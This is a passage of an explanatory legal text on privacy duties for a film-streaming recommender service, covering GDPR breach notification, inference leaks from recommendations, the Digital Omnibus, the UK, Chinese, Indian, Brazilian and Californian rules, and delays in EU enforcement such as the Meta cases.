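Suppose the film company sends its viewing events to an analytics vendor, which is a processor. On Saturday 12 September an intruder copies files from the vendor's storage. The vendor notices on Monday night and phones the company at 9:00 on Tuesday.

| Time | What the company knows | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | An intruder has copied some of its users' data. | The 72 hours begin. It stops sending events to the vendor and opens a breach record. |
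| Tuesday 17:00 | The main file covers about 200,000 users, with six months of events for each, under random account codes. | A few known films can identify a person, so it cannot call a risk unlikely. It will report. |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The intruder also took a table that links the codes to email addresses. | The risk is now high. It will also tell the users. |
| Wednesday 16:00 | Nobody knows yet how the intruder got in. | It sends the authority a first report with approximate numbers. |
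| Thursday 12:00 | About 4,000 of the users had asked the company to delete their data, and the vendor had confirmed the deletion. | It starts emailing everyone in the file, including those 4,000. |
| Friday 9:00 | The entry route is still unknown. | The 72 hours end. It has already reported, and now sends the authority what it has learned since Wednesday. |

At 300 events per user a month, six months of data for 200,000 users comes to 360 million events. The company can give estimates of both users and events in its first report, because Article 33 requires only approximate numbers. The report must also describe the likely consequences and the measures taken, and give a contact. The company should say what it does not yet know and agree with the authority when it will send the rest. If it waits until the following Monday for an exact count, it will be three days late and will have to explain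 why. Reporting early carries little risk, since the GDPR has no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

The company in the example has its main establishment in Dublin, so it reports to the Irish authority even if most of the 200,000 users live in Spain. A company with no establishment in the EU must notify the authority of every member state where affected users live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

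The Wednesday discovery raises the risk to high because of what the histories reveal. The EDPB lists discrimination, damage to reputation, fraud and the reversal of pseudonymisation, which here means linking a code to a person again, among the harms a breach can cause. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but nobody can change the fact that Marta watched nine films about leaving a religious community. A blackmailer needs only her email address and the nine titles. The threat can work even if the thief draws the wrong conclusion about her from the titles, because her family may draw the same one.

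If the vendor's files also contained derived labels, such as "probably a parent" or "probably Catholic", the thief could sort the 200,000 rows by religion in seconds without reading the histories. The company should check which labels and titles the files contain, but it does not need to work out which users are in danger, because that would mean building a new list of sensitive inferences during a breach. It is safer to treat everyone in the file as high-risk.

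No 72-hour limit applies to the message to users, which has to go out as soon as possible. Where people face an immediate threat, the company may even have to warn them before it reports to the authority. The message could read:

*On 12 September someone copied files from a company that analyses data for us. They contained your email address and a record of the films you opened in our app since March, but not your password or payment details. Someone could use them to embarrass you or to send you convincing scam emails. We have stopped sending data to this supplier and are investigating how it happened. Do not reply to anyone who threatens to publish your history, and report the threat to the police. You can reach our data protection officer at the address below.*

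A company can be fined heavily for leaving required information out of a breach notice. In October 2024 the French mobile operator Free Mobile learned that an intruder had reached data from 24 million subscriber contracts, including bank account numbers. It notified the CNIL, the French data protection authority, emailed its customers and set up a free phone line. According to Jarbekk and Axelsson, in *Privacy Corner*, the email left out the likely consequences, what the company had done about the breach and how people could protect themselves. The CNIL fined Free Mobile €27 million for the incomplete email, for weak security and for keeping millions of former subscribers' records without justification.

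### Breaches of viewing and purchase histories

The real case closest to the example involves Pornhub and Mixpanel, an analytics company. Mixpanel detected an attack on 8 November 2025 and announced it on 27 November. On 12 December Pornhub told users of its paid service that the incident had exposed analytics data about some of them. A group of extortionists said it had more than 200 million records of what subscribers had searched for, watched and downloaded, including email addresses, video titles, locations and times. Several former customers confirmed to Reuters that records about them were genuine, though years old. Pornhub said passwords and payment details were safe.

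Mixpanel disputed that the data came from its November incident and said that an employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed them, legitimately, in 2023. Pornhub said that it had stopped working with Mixpanel in 2021, and nobody needed four-year-old viewing records at a former supplier to recommend videos. If either company had deleted the records when the contract ended, the extortionists would have had nothing to threaten people with. The dispute also makes it hard to say when the 72-hour reporting period began, because a company that does not know where the data came from may not know whether or when its own security failed.

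A company's first estimate of a breach can be far too low. In November 2025 Coupang, South Korea's largest online shop, reported unauthorised access to about 4,500 accounts. On 29 November it raised the figure to 33.7 million, equal to more than half the country's population. The access had begun in June, and the data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, delivery addresses and some order histories. The order histories were a small part of the breach. Government investigators reported in February 2026 that a former employee had viewed pages listing delivery addresses about 148 million times, but pages listing orders only about 100,000 times.

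The investigators also found that Coupang had missed the 24-hour reporting deadline in Korea's network security law. Their investigation was separate from the data protection authority's. The maximum fine for missing the deadline was 30 million won, or about €17,000, which would give a company with 33 million customers little reason to report sooner.

In Britain, the retailer Marks & Spencer disclosed a cyberattack on 22 April 2025 but told customers only on 13 May that the attackers had taken personal data. The data could include contact details, dates of birth and online order histories, but the company said it contained no usable card details or passwords. The company did not publish the number of people affected. It may have needed the three weeks to establish what had been taken. But a company can warn customers when it suspects data theft, before it has proof, and these customers faced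 the risk of scams from the start.

### When recommendations reveal someone's history

A recommender system can also reveal a person's history without anyone copying a file. In the earlier example with three customers, the system recommended *Stalker* to Ben because Marta had watched it. If he knew that she was the only other person who had watched *Solaris*, he could work out that she had also watched *Stalker*.

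Calandrino and colleagues showed in 2011 that something similar was possible on real services. They tracked changes in the public lists of related items on sites such as Amazon, Last.fm and LibraryThing. By combining these changes with a little knowledge of what a person had already bought or rated, they could infer some of the person's other choices, often reliably. This was harder on large services with stable data than on small ones, and popular items revealed less than obscure ones.

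Later research has mostly studied the narrower problem of membership inference. Minxing Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that an attacker can sometimes tell from the recommended items alone, without seeing the scores behind them, whether someone's records were in the training data. Jiajie He and colleagues reported in 2025 that the problem extends to recommenders built on large language models, whose instructions may include other users' histories as examples. Both studies were experiments on research datasets, so they do not establish how often anyone attacks a working service this way.

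Whether such a leak is a breach depends on the words "breach of security". The company can argue that its security held, because the system worked as designed, nobody entered without permission and Ben only read his own recommendations. An inference is also uncertain, unlike a stolen log, which is a copy of the facts. However, Article 4 covers unauthorised disclosure as well as intrusion, and Marta never authorised the company to tell Ben what she watches. The EDPB also points out that internal processing can cause a security incident without an outside attack.

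The stronger view is probably that deliberate extraction is a breach. Someone who systematically queries the app to reconstruct other people's histories obtains access that the company never meant to give, and Article 32 requires the company to protect against known methods of doing so. If Ben merely guesses that a recommendation came from Marta, that is probably not a breach, because it is hard to identify a security failure. A bug that shows Marta's "Because you watched" row on Ben's screen is much more clearly a breach, since it discloses her data.

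Even a company that accepts this view will struggle to apply the reporting rules. If a researcher sends it a working demonstration, it has clear evidence, and the 72 hours may start then. But its servers will show only ordinary requests for recommendations, so it may never learn whether anyone else used the method, or on whom. It can at least report what the researcher did, and keep films with very few viewers out of collaborative recommendations. Even if it decides that no breach has occurred, it still has to fix the weakness.

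### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Omnibus, which is not yet law on these points, would require fewer breach reports and allow more time to make them. The table compares today's rule with the Commission's proposal and the Council's position. The Council's threshold comes from the June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position member states agreed in October also allows 96 hours.

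| | GDPR today | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the authority | All, unless a risk is unlikely | Those likely to cause a high risk | Those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | Data protection authority | A single EU entry point | An entry point in each member state |
| Breaches to tell people about | Those likely to cause a high risk | No change | No change |
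| Breaches to record | All | All | All |

The most important change is the higher threshold for reporting. Supporters argue that authorities receive many reports of trivial mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, and that companies waste time writing them. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026. The objection is that companies would assess their own breaches with nobody checking. Today the authority sees medium-risk breaches and can order a company to warn people. If a company wrongly judged the risk not to be high under the new rule, neither the authority nor the users would hear of the breach.

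In the example, the company knew by 17:00 on Tuesday that 200,000 histories were missing, but believed they were labelled only with random codes. Under the current rules, it has to report this. Under the new threshold, it could argue that coded histories do not create a high risk, although knowing a few titles in a person's history can be enough to identify them. The company would still have to record its reasoning, but an authority that does not know about the breach is unlikely to ask for the record.

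The extra day would make less difference. It would move the example's deadline from Friday to Saturday morning, and the company could already report in phases if facts were missing. A small company with one lawyer would welcome the time. The people affected would lose little, because the duty to warn them without undue delay would stay the same.

The Commission and the Council disagree about where companies should report. The Commission wants one EU portal for data breaches and for incidents under several cybersecurity laws. According to White, the Council prefers national portals that allow for differences between member states' laws. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council would also add an EU-level information point. In comments published by the Council of the EU, one government warned that a stricter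 definition of the national portal could exclude existing arrangements that serve the purpose, while Denmark would have preferred more simplification.

Industry groups side with the Commission. The software association BSA and its co-signatories argue that national portals would do little for companies that operate across borders. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, wants one portal and one form for all the relevant laws, and complains that the laws set different deadlines. Their argument is sound for an incident that falls under several laws. For example, if outside sellers trade on the film app, the company may have to report a serious intrusion under both the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. For a data breach alone, a company based in Dublin already reports to one authority, so an EU portal would save it very little work. The portal would help a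 company outside the EU much more, since that company may now have to notify more than twenty authorities.

Both texts would also give companies a common reporting form and a list of circumstances that make a high risk likely. The EDPB adopted a draft of the form on 10 June 2026 and consulted on it until 5 August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The list could matter more than the form. If it included long viewing or purchase histories, with or without names, Tuesday's facts alone would require the film company to report, and the higher threshold would be much less dangerous for people like Marta.

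## How other countries' laws frame the same duties

Suppose the film company opens its app to customers in the United Kingdom, China, India and Brazil. Its interaction log, embeddings and weekly training run stay the same, but four more laws now apply to them. Each law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in its country, so the company must comply even if it keeps its servers in Dublin.

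Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD in Portuguese) took effect in September 2020, and China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect in November 2021. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the duties in the table will not bind companies until May 2027.

| Law | What the company must tell people | When it needs consent first | What it must delete | When it must report a breach |
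|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Purposes, legal ground, recipients, retention and rights | For most trackers and special-category data, and wherever no other ground fits | Data it no longer needs or no longer has a ground to use | To the authority within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely; to people if a high risk is likely |
| UK | As in the EU | As in the EU, with more exemptions for trackers | As in the EU | As in the EU |
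| China | Purposes, methods, kinds of data and retention, and in outline how the recommendation algorithm works | Unless a contract or another listed ground makes the use necessary | Data it no longer needs, data whose consent the person has withdrawn, and user tags the person removes | At once, to the authority and to people, though it need not tell people if it has prevented the harm |
| India (from May 2027) | Each kind of data, its purpose, and how to withdraw consent and complain | Almost always | Data whose purpose has ended or whose consent the person has withdrawn, after a minimum of one year | At once, to people and the authority, with details to the authority within 72 hours, whatever the risk |
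| Brazil | Purposes, duration, sharing and rights | Where contract, legitimate interests or another ground does not fit | Unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully used data, and data it holds by consent | Within three working days, to the authority and to people, if there is a relevant risk |

The rules on consent would change the app most. In the EU, the film company can probably rely on legitimate interests, rather than consent, to rank films by six months of rentals. British and Brazilian law offer the same ground, but Chinese and Indian law do not, so the company may have to get users' consent there before the ranking starts.

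### What Britain changed in 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 and amends the UK's version of the GDPR. Most of its data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. A duty to run a complaints procedure was due to follow on 19 June, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority.

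Much of the Act hardly affects film suggestions. A&O Shearman's *Key Data Protection Changes Under The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes new "recognised legitimate interests", which let a company use data without weighing its interests against the person's. These cover matters such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, so the film company still has to pass the ordinary three-step test.

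The new tracker exemptions are more useful. A company can now collect statistics on how people use its service, to improve it, without asking for consent. It must still explain this and let people opt out. The film company could count how many customers abandon a trailer. Measuring Marta's pauses to choose her films is different, because it produces a profile of one person. Another exemption lets a site adapt its appearance or functions to a user's preferences, and a retailer in FNAC's position would probably try to rely on it. That would stretch the exemption a long way, since it seems meant for settings such as language and layout.

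For access requests, the company now has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. It can also pause the response deadline while it waits for the person to clarify a request, a change recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection regulation provisions in Data (Use and Access) Act*. The company might argue that searching old training files for Marta's rows is disproportionate. That argument would be harder to make about her embedding, which the servers look up every time she opens the app.

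Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a recruiter who reads only the 20 applications that software ranks highest may be unable to rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for rejecting the rest. Britain now allows this unless the decision uses special-category data. Applicants there still have the right to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

### TikTok and the data of British teenagers

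The British case most directly about recommendation is the ICO's inquiry, begun in early 2025, into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to choose videos for them (*Investigations announced into how social media and video sharing platforms*, 2025). The regulator was worried that feeds built on children's activity could show them harmful content.

The ICO sent TikTok an information notice, a formal demand for documents. TikTok appealed, arguing that the notice concerned data used for artistic, academic, literary and journalistic purposes, which has special protection under British law. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025) explains that TikTok did not have to hand anything over during the appeal. As of December 2025, the ICO was still defending the notice in a tribunal.

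TikTok had already made a similar argument in another case. In April 2023 the ICO had fined it £12.7 million over the data of children under 13 who used the app between May 2018 and July 2020. British law requires the regulator to get a court's permission before fining a company over processing "for the special purposes", and TikTok said that its processing was for artistic purposes. In the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), three judges rejected this. They held that the processing itself must have an artistic purpose, and that helping to distribute artistic material is not enough. According to Slaughter and May's *Creative differences*, the judges found TikTok's algorithm "unaware of, and indifferent to" the artistic character of a video.

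This was a sensible result. If TikTok had won, the ICO might have needed a court's permission to fine any platform over a feed that carries users' creative work. The same exemption can also excuse companies from giving notices and answering access requests, so reading it broadly would have weakened those duties.

TikTok then dropped its appeal against the fine and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The article does not distinguish this appeal from the one over the information notice, so it is unclear whether the regulator can now get the documents about teenagers' feeds.

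Two other cases have also not yet established what a recommender system may do with a teenager's history. *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Reddit gave up its appeal against a £14.47 million fine over missing age checks and a missing risk assessment. The ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) reports that the regulator asked Meta in December 2025 how Instagram's recommender systems use children's data.

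Under the ICO's code for children's services, profiling of children should be off by default unless the service has a compelling reason to turn it on. A British child's account with the film company should therefore probably open with a bestseller list. The company also should not rely on the birth date a child types in. The Upper Tribunal had little sympathy for TikTok's complaint that under-13s had deceived it, when TikTok had made a commercial choice not to check their ages.

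### China's off switch and user tags

Article 24 of the PIPL requires a company to make automated decisions based on personal data transparent and fair, and forbids using them to set unreasonably different prices for different people. If Marta's history suggests she would pay more for *Stalker*, the company cannot simply charge her more. When a company uses automated decisions to push information or market goods to someone, it must also offer an option that does not rely on that person's characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse to let software alone decide.

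China's rule on pushed information covers ordinary film suggestions, but Article 22 of the GDPR rarely does. A second set of Chinese rules, in force since 1 March 2022, deals only with recommendation algorithms. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, note that the final version involves more ministries in administering the rules than the draft, which named only the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

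Article 16 of China's 2022 rules requires a provider to tell users prominently that it uses algorithmic recommendation, and to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 17 gives users an option that ignores their personal characteristics, or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. If they use the switch, the provider must stop the recommendations immediately. The provider must also let users choose or delete the tags it uses to target them. China Briefing's *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* describes users' control over these tags as perhaps the most significant requirement.

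The EU's nearest equivalent, Article 38 of the DSA, applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. The Chinese rule has no size threshold, so the film app would need the switch whether it had 2,000 accounts or 2 million.

Deleting tags takes more engineering. Marta opens a page that lists the tags "fond of slow crime dramas" and "probably a parent", and deletes the second. The software recalculates her interests from the log every week, so the tag would return at the next update. To prevent this, the company has to record the deletion and check every new set of tags against that record. It should also stop the model from using the deleted tag as an input.

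Even then, her list may not change much. Her embedding can reflect the same cartoons and family films without any label, and Article 17 refers to tags. A company that uses only embeddings could show its users an empty tag page and claim to comply. A better design would let Marta exclude particular films or genres from the viewing history used to calculate her embedding, and would then recalculate it, but the rule does not clearly require this.

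The app needs a separate consent design for China. The PIPL has no legitimate-interests ground, and a contract justifies using only the data it requires. The law also bars a company from refusing service to someone who withholds consent, unless the service needs the data. Rules from 2021 list the data that common kinds of app may insist on for their basic functions, and they list none for searching and playing films. The app should therefore work for someone who refuses all personalisation, although paying for a rental will produce some data.

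The PIPL has an exception to its deletion duty that the GDPR lacks. If deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 lets the company keep the data, provided that it only stores and protects them. This would help with back-ups, but less with a trained model that ranks films every day, because the company is using the model, not just storing it.

The 2022 rules also serve purposes unrelated to privacy. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national policies, describes an obligation on providers to "actively spread positive energy", a phrase for content that the authorities approve of. When a user turns off personalisation, the provider may still have to give prominence to this content.

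Chinese authorities have enforced the rules mainly through registration and campaigns. Providers whose services can influence public opinion have to register their algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration published a first list of 30 in August 2022. In November 2024, the agency and three other bodies began a campaign of almost three months against problems such as prices that differ between customers and feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content. Platforms had to examine their own systems and correct any problems they found.

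This is good evidence that the authorities take the rules seriously, but little evidence of whether the switches work. Public decisions that name a company, describe a faulty switch and explain the penalty are hard to find. The 2022 rules provide for warnings, and for fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about €12,000) if a provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. The PIPL allows far larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell how often providers have been penalised under either set of rules for ignoring someone's choice.

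### India's reliance on consent

Under the Indian Act, a company may use personal data with consent or for a short list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and some employment purposes. The list does not include contract or legitimate interests. One listed use covers data that a person supplies voluntarily for a stated purpose. It would let the company use Marta's payment details to rent her a film, but it is a poor basis for profiling her afterwards.

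In the EU, the film app's consent screen asked Marta about pause measurements and advertising. In India, it would therefore also have to ask whether the app may rank films by her rentals and train the model on them. The notice must list each kind of data and its purpose, and she must be able to read it in English or any of 22 Indian languages. Until she agrees, the app would show her bestsellers.

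If 30% of 2 million Indian customers refused to let their histories be used for training, the model would lose 600,000 histories, and suggestions of obscure films would worsen most. This is a drawback of relying on consent. Consent may also give customers less control than it seems to, because people who face five questions before they can watch a film tend to tap whatever gets them to the film fastest.

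Children's accounts need the largest change. The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires a parent's verifiable consent and, with some exceptions, forbids tracking or monitoring children's behaviour. Ranking films by a 17-year-old's viewing history looks very much like monitoring, even if a parent has agreed. In India, the company would need to find out which users are minors and give them all a list of films that isn't based on profiling.

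The 2025 Rules, which supply the details of the Act, set a deadline for erasing inactive users' data. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that social media services with at least 20 million registered users in India, and gaming services with at least 5 million, must erase a user's data three years after the user last contacted them. Online shops with 20 million users have the same deadline. For people who had already stopped using a service when the Rules began, the three years run from the date the Rules began. The company must warn users at least 48 hours before the period ends, and they can keep their data by logging in.

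With 2 million accounts, the film app is far below these thresholds. It still has to erase data when someone withdraws consent or the purpose for holding it has plainly ended, but it can decide how long to keep data from dormant accounts.

However, the Rules also require a company to keep personal data and the logs of their use for at least one year, so that they are available for government purposes such as state security. This conflicts with the six-month retention period that suits the film company's ranking. Suppose Marta rents *Stalker* in India on 14 March 2028. Under its EU schedule, the company would delete the viewing events on 14 September 2028, but in India it would have to keep them until 14 March 2029. For the extra six months, it should keep them in a store that the ranking and training software cannot read. A deletion request would not shorten the year, and the company has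 to tell the customer this when it replies.

Almost none of the duties in India's Act are in force yet. The government published the Rules on 13 November 2025, but only the definitions and the provisions on the new Data Protection Board took effect at once, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The rule on consent managers, which are registered firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The duties on notice, security, erasure and data breaches start 18 months after publication. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* describes the board as operational, but it cannot penalise violations of duties that do not yet apply. There is therefore no evidence of how India enforces consent rules for recommendations, and predictions about how strictly the board will read the Act are guesswork.

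### Brazil's right to a review

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. A label such as "probably a parent" is arguably part of a consumer profile, so Marta could ask the company to review it even though it only affects which films she sees.

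The remedy is weaker than in the EU. Brazil's original text required a human reviewer, but the final law does not. In 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore the requirement. The company could therefore run the profile through its software again and send her the result. If she asks, it must also explain the criteria and procedures, except where that would reveal trade secrets. If it withholds them for that reason, the data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the system for discrimination.

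To comply, the film company could put a "Review this" button beside each inferred interest. If Marta pressed it, the company would recalculate the label without the events she says are misleading and show her which ones had affected it. A human reviewer would be worth the cost for a rejected job application, but probably not for an inferred interest in cartoons.

The choice of legal ground matters more in Brazil than in the EU. If the company holds Marta's data with her consent, she can have it deleted. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can demand deletion only of unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully used data, and she can object only if the company has broken the law. A company that gives its Brazilian customers the EU's right to object would do more than the LGPD requires, but would need to maintain only one version of the "Personalisation off" switch.

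Courts have begun to apply Article 20, but not to entertainment. In 2024 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice heard the case of a driver whom the ride-hailing company 99 had removed from its app. The court accepted that drivers can ask for a review of such automated decisions, but ruled against this one. The ANPD came closer to recommender systems in November 2024, when it ordered TikTok to disable the feed that people could watch without registering, because it was concerned that TikTok was using children's data without checking anyone's age. Neither case establishes how much a film service must explain about an ordinary list of suggestions.

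### One breach under five deadlines

In the earlier analytics vendor example, the film company hears of the breach at 9:00 on a Tuesday and learns at 17:00 that it affects about 200,000 users. The EU and UK deadlines for telling the authorities fall at 9:00 on Friday.

Brazil's deadline also falls on Friday, but the company must notify the users as well as the authority by then. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil data protection authority publishes regulation on notification of security incident* (2024) gives the deadline for both as three business days. If the vendor had phoned on a Friday, the company would have had until Wednesday in Brazil but only until Monday in the EU. The duty applies to incidents that may cause relevant risk or damage, and the ANPD's regulation (2024) includes large-scale data among the factors. A file on 200,000 people would probably qualify. According to official slides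 on gov.br, the company may send a preliminary report first and add the missing facts within 20 working days.

From May 2027, India will have the strictest breach notification rule. India Briefing's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Rules 2025 Notified* reports that companies must inform affected users immediately and the Data Protection Board within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline applies to the detailed report, and the board must also get a first description without delay. The rule has no risk threshold, so a company that emails one customer's receipt to another must tell both the first customer and the board. India may therefore see the notification fatigue that the EU's higher threshold is meant to prevent.

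India's cybersecurity rules already set a shorter deadline. Since 2022, companies have had to report data breaches and other listed incidents to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours of noticing them. In the example, that deadline falls at 15:00 on Tuesday, two hours before the company knows how many users the file covers.

China's PIPL requires immediate notice to the authority and the people affected but sets no deadline in hours. Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 add a four-hour limit for larger incidents, which include leaks of more than 1 million people's data. A file on 200,000 people is below that figure, but a copy of the whole interaction log, with 2 million accounts, is above it.

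A company that serves all these countries needs to prepare three things in advance: a list of contacts in each country, a contract that requires the vendor to call within an hour or two of a breach, and a draft of a short first report that makes sense without a user count. It also has to be able to sort a stolen file by country quickly, which is difficult if the vendor received only random codes. The company can solve this by keeping the link between codes and countries on its own servers, where an intruder in the vendor's systems cannot reach it.

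### California lets people opt out

California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), takes a different approach from all these laws. A company can generally collect and use personal data without asking first, as long as it gives notice. Adults have a right to stop the company from selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services. For customers under 16, the company needs permission before it sells their data or shares it for this kind of advertising.

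That right does not cover most of the film app's recommendation system. The company must let Marta opt out if it sells her rental history or shares it for advertising, but it can use that history to rank films and train its model without offering her a choice.

The state has enforced this right against streaming services. In January 2024 the attorney general began examining how they handled opt-outs. The first case ended on 30 October 2025 with a $530,000 settlement with Sling TV, an internet television service, according to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $530,000 CCPA Settlement with Sling TV*. The state alleged that Sling's opt-out methods were hard to use on its website, on phones and in its apps. The judgment requires an opt-out control inside the app and children's profiles with selling and sharing turned off by default, according to White & Case's *California's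 Attorney General reaches $530,000 settlement with streaming service provider*.

Disney followed on 11 February 2026 with a $2.75 million settlement. According to Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, this was then the largest settlement under the CCPA; the health publisher Healthline had paid $1.55 million in July 2025. The complaint concerned targeted advertising across Disney+, Hulu and ESPN+, as Data Protection Report's *Partial compliance is noncompliance* (2026) explains. The attorney general alleged that opt-out switches often applied only to the service and device the customer was using at the time. A separate web form stopped Disney from sharing data through its own advertising platform, but not through other companies' code in its apps.

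A company that identifies logged-in users for advertising can hardly claim that it can't identify them when they opt out. The film company can use the same account-wide record for opt-outs in California and for Marta's withdrawal of consent in the EU.

These settlements are good evidence that California checks whether opt-outs work, but they contain almost nothing about recommendations. Because both companies settled, no court tested the state's allegations. The penalties are small for a company of Disney's size, though the orders to rebuild the controls may cost more.

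California's breach notification law would also have required less after the vendor breach. It applies only to listed kinds of data, such as identity numbers, medical information and logins with their passwords. The stolen file held email addresses and viewing histories, so the company probably would not have had to notify its Californian customers.

American law does restrict the disclosure of viewing records. The Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute from 1988, generally forbids companies that rent or sell videos to disclose which titles an identifiable customer obtained, unless the customer has agreed in writing. In 2009, customers sued Netflix under the act over the ratings it had released for its contest. Netflix settled in March 2010 and cancelled a planned second contest. The act lets the film company use its own records to rank films, but before sending American customers'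 named histories to an outside vendor, the company should get their consent or confirm that one of the act's narrow exceptions applies.

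## Why enforcement has been slow and how compliance can be tested

Suppose Marta lives in Spain and suspects that the film app still uses her history after she switched personalisation off. She can complain to the Spanish data protection authority, but it can't decide the case alone. When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment leads the case, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The film company is in Dublin, as are the European headquarters of Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn, so the complaint goes to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

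### How a complaint travels between authorities

The DPC investigates, hears the company and writes a draft decision, which it sends to the other authorities concerned. If one of them raises a serious objection that the DPC won't accept, the DPC refers the dispute to the EDPB, which settles it in a binding decision. The DPC then issues the final decision, and the company can appeal.

The table follows a complaint about Facebook that noyb filed in 2018.

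| Stage | Time limit | Facebook complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority passes the complaint on | None | Filed in Austria on 25 May 2018 |
| Lead authority investigates and writes a draft | None | Draft in October 2021 |
| Other authorities object | Four weeks | Ten objected |
| Lead authority tries to settle the objections | None overall | Failed, so the case went to the EDPB |
| EDPB issues a binding decision | One month, or two in complex cases | 5 December 2022 |
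| Lead authority issues the final decision | One month | 31 December 2022 |
| Courts hear an appeal | None, though the company has 28 days to lodge it | Pending in April 2026 |
| Company pays | 28 days from a payment notice, once a court has confirmed the fine | Not yet due |

The GDPR sets deadlines only for the short stages of a case. The draft decision came about 40 months after the complaint, and the final decision another 15 months later. The appeal had lasted more than three years by April 2026.

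Delay can also destroy evidence. The film company retrains its model every week and keeps events for 24 months. If a decision took 55 months, as the one on Facebook did, the company would have replaced the model almost 240 times. It would also have deleted the events Marta complained about, unless the authority had told it to keep them.

Companies therefore have a reason to care which authority leads a case. In a case about Microsoft's software for schools, Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was the controller. Jarbekk and Axelsson report that the Austrian authority decided the American parent made the relevant decisions and ruled on the case itself. noyb filed a complaint in France about Google's Android system on the same day as its Facebook complaint. Google's Irish company did not yet control that data, so no lead authority was involved. The French authority fined Google €50 million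 in January 2019, less than eight months after the complaint, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

The one-stop shop does not apply to the ePrivacy tracker rule either. EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* lists France's €325 million fine on Google as a national case, although one of the two companies fined was Irish. National cases can still be slow. The FNAC case took three years from complaint to fine.

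### The complaints against Meta

The EU General Court's *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025) records that the Facebook complaint was one of three that noyb filed against Meta's services on behalf of people in Austria, Belgium and Germany. The others concerned Instagram and WhatsApp. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta had told users that they had to accept new terms to keep using its services. The complainants called this forced consent. Meta replied that it was relying on its contract with users, under which it provided a personalised service that included personalised advertising.

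In its draft decision on Facebook, the DPC accepted that Meta could rely on the contract in principle. It objected mainly that Meta had not explained this clearly, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Other authorities replied that if a company only had to mention a use of data in its terms, it could avoid asking for consent to almost anything. The EDPB agreed with them and ruled out the contract ground for behavioural advertising.

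The DPC announced its final decisions on 4 January 2023. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave the company three months to comply, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023). The Facebook fine was nearly six times the highest figure in the draft. Without the EDPB's intervention, Meta would have paid less and could have kept relying on the same legal ground.

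The board had also told the DPC to investigate whether Meta used special-category data. The DPC considered this an overreach and sued. On 29 January 2025 the General Court ruled that other authorities can object to the scope of an investigation, and that the board can order the lead authority to widen it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote that noyb's complaint, nearly seven years after it was filed, was "no further advanced than it was in 2018", which is true of the special-category question but not of the legal ground for advertising.

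Meta's changes of legal ground prolonged the dispute. In April 2023 it moved from contract to legitimate interests, which the CJEU rejected that July. Ten days later Norway's authority used an urgency procedure to ban Meta's behavioural advertising on either ground for three months, with a daily penalty of 1 million kroner (about €90,000). In October the EDPB told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. In November Meta began asking users to either consent or pay, and authorities had to start a new assessment of that model.

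The Norwegian ban shows that authorities can act within months. But Norway could rely on the Irish decisions and a new CJEU judgment, so it did not have to settle the legal question first.

### What happens to a fine after the decision

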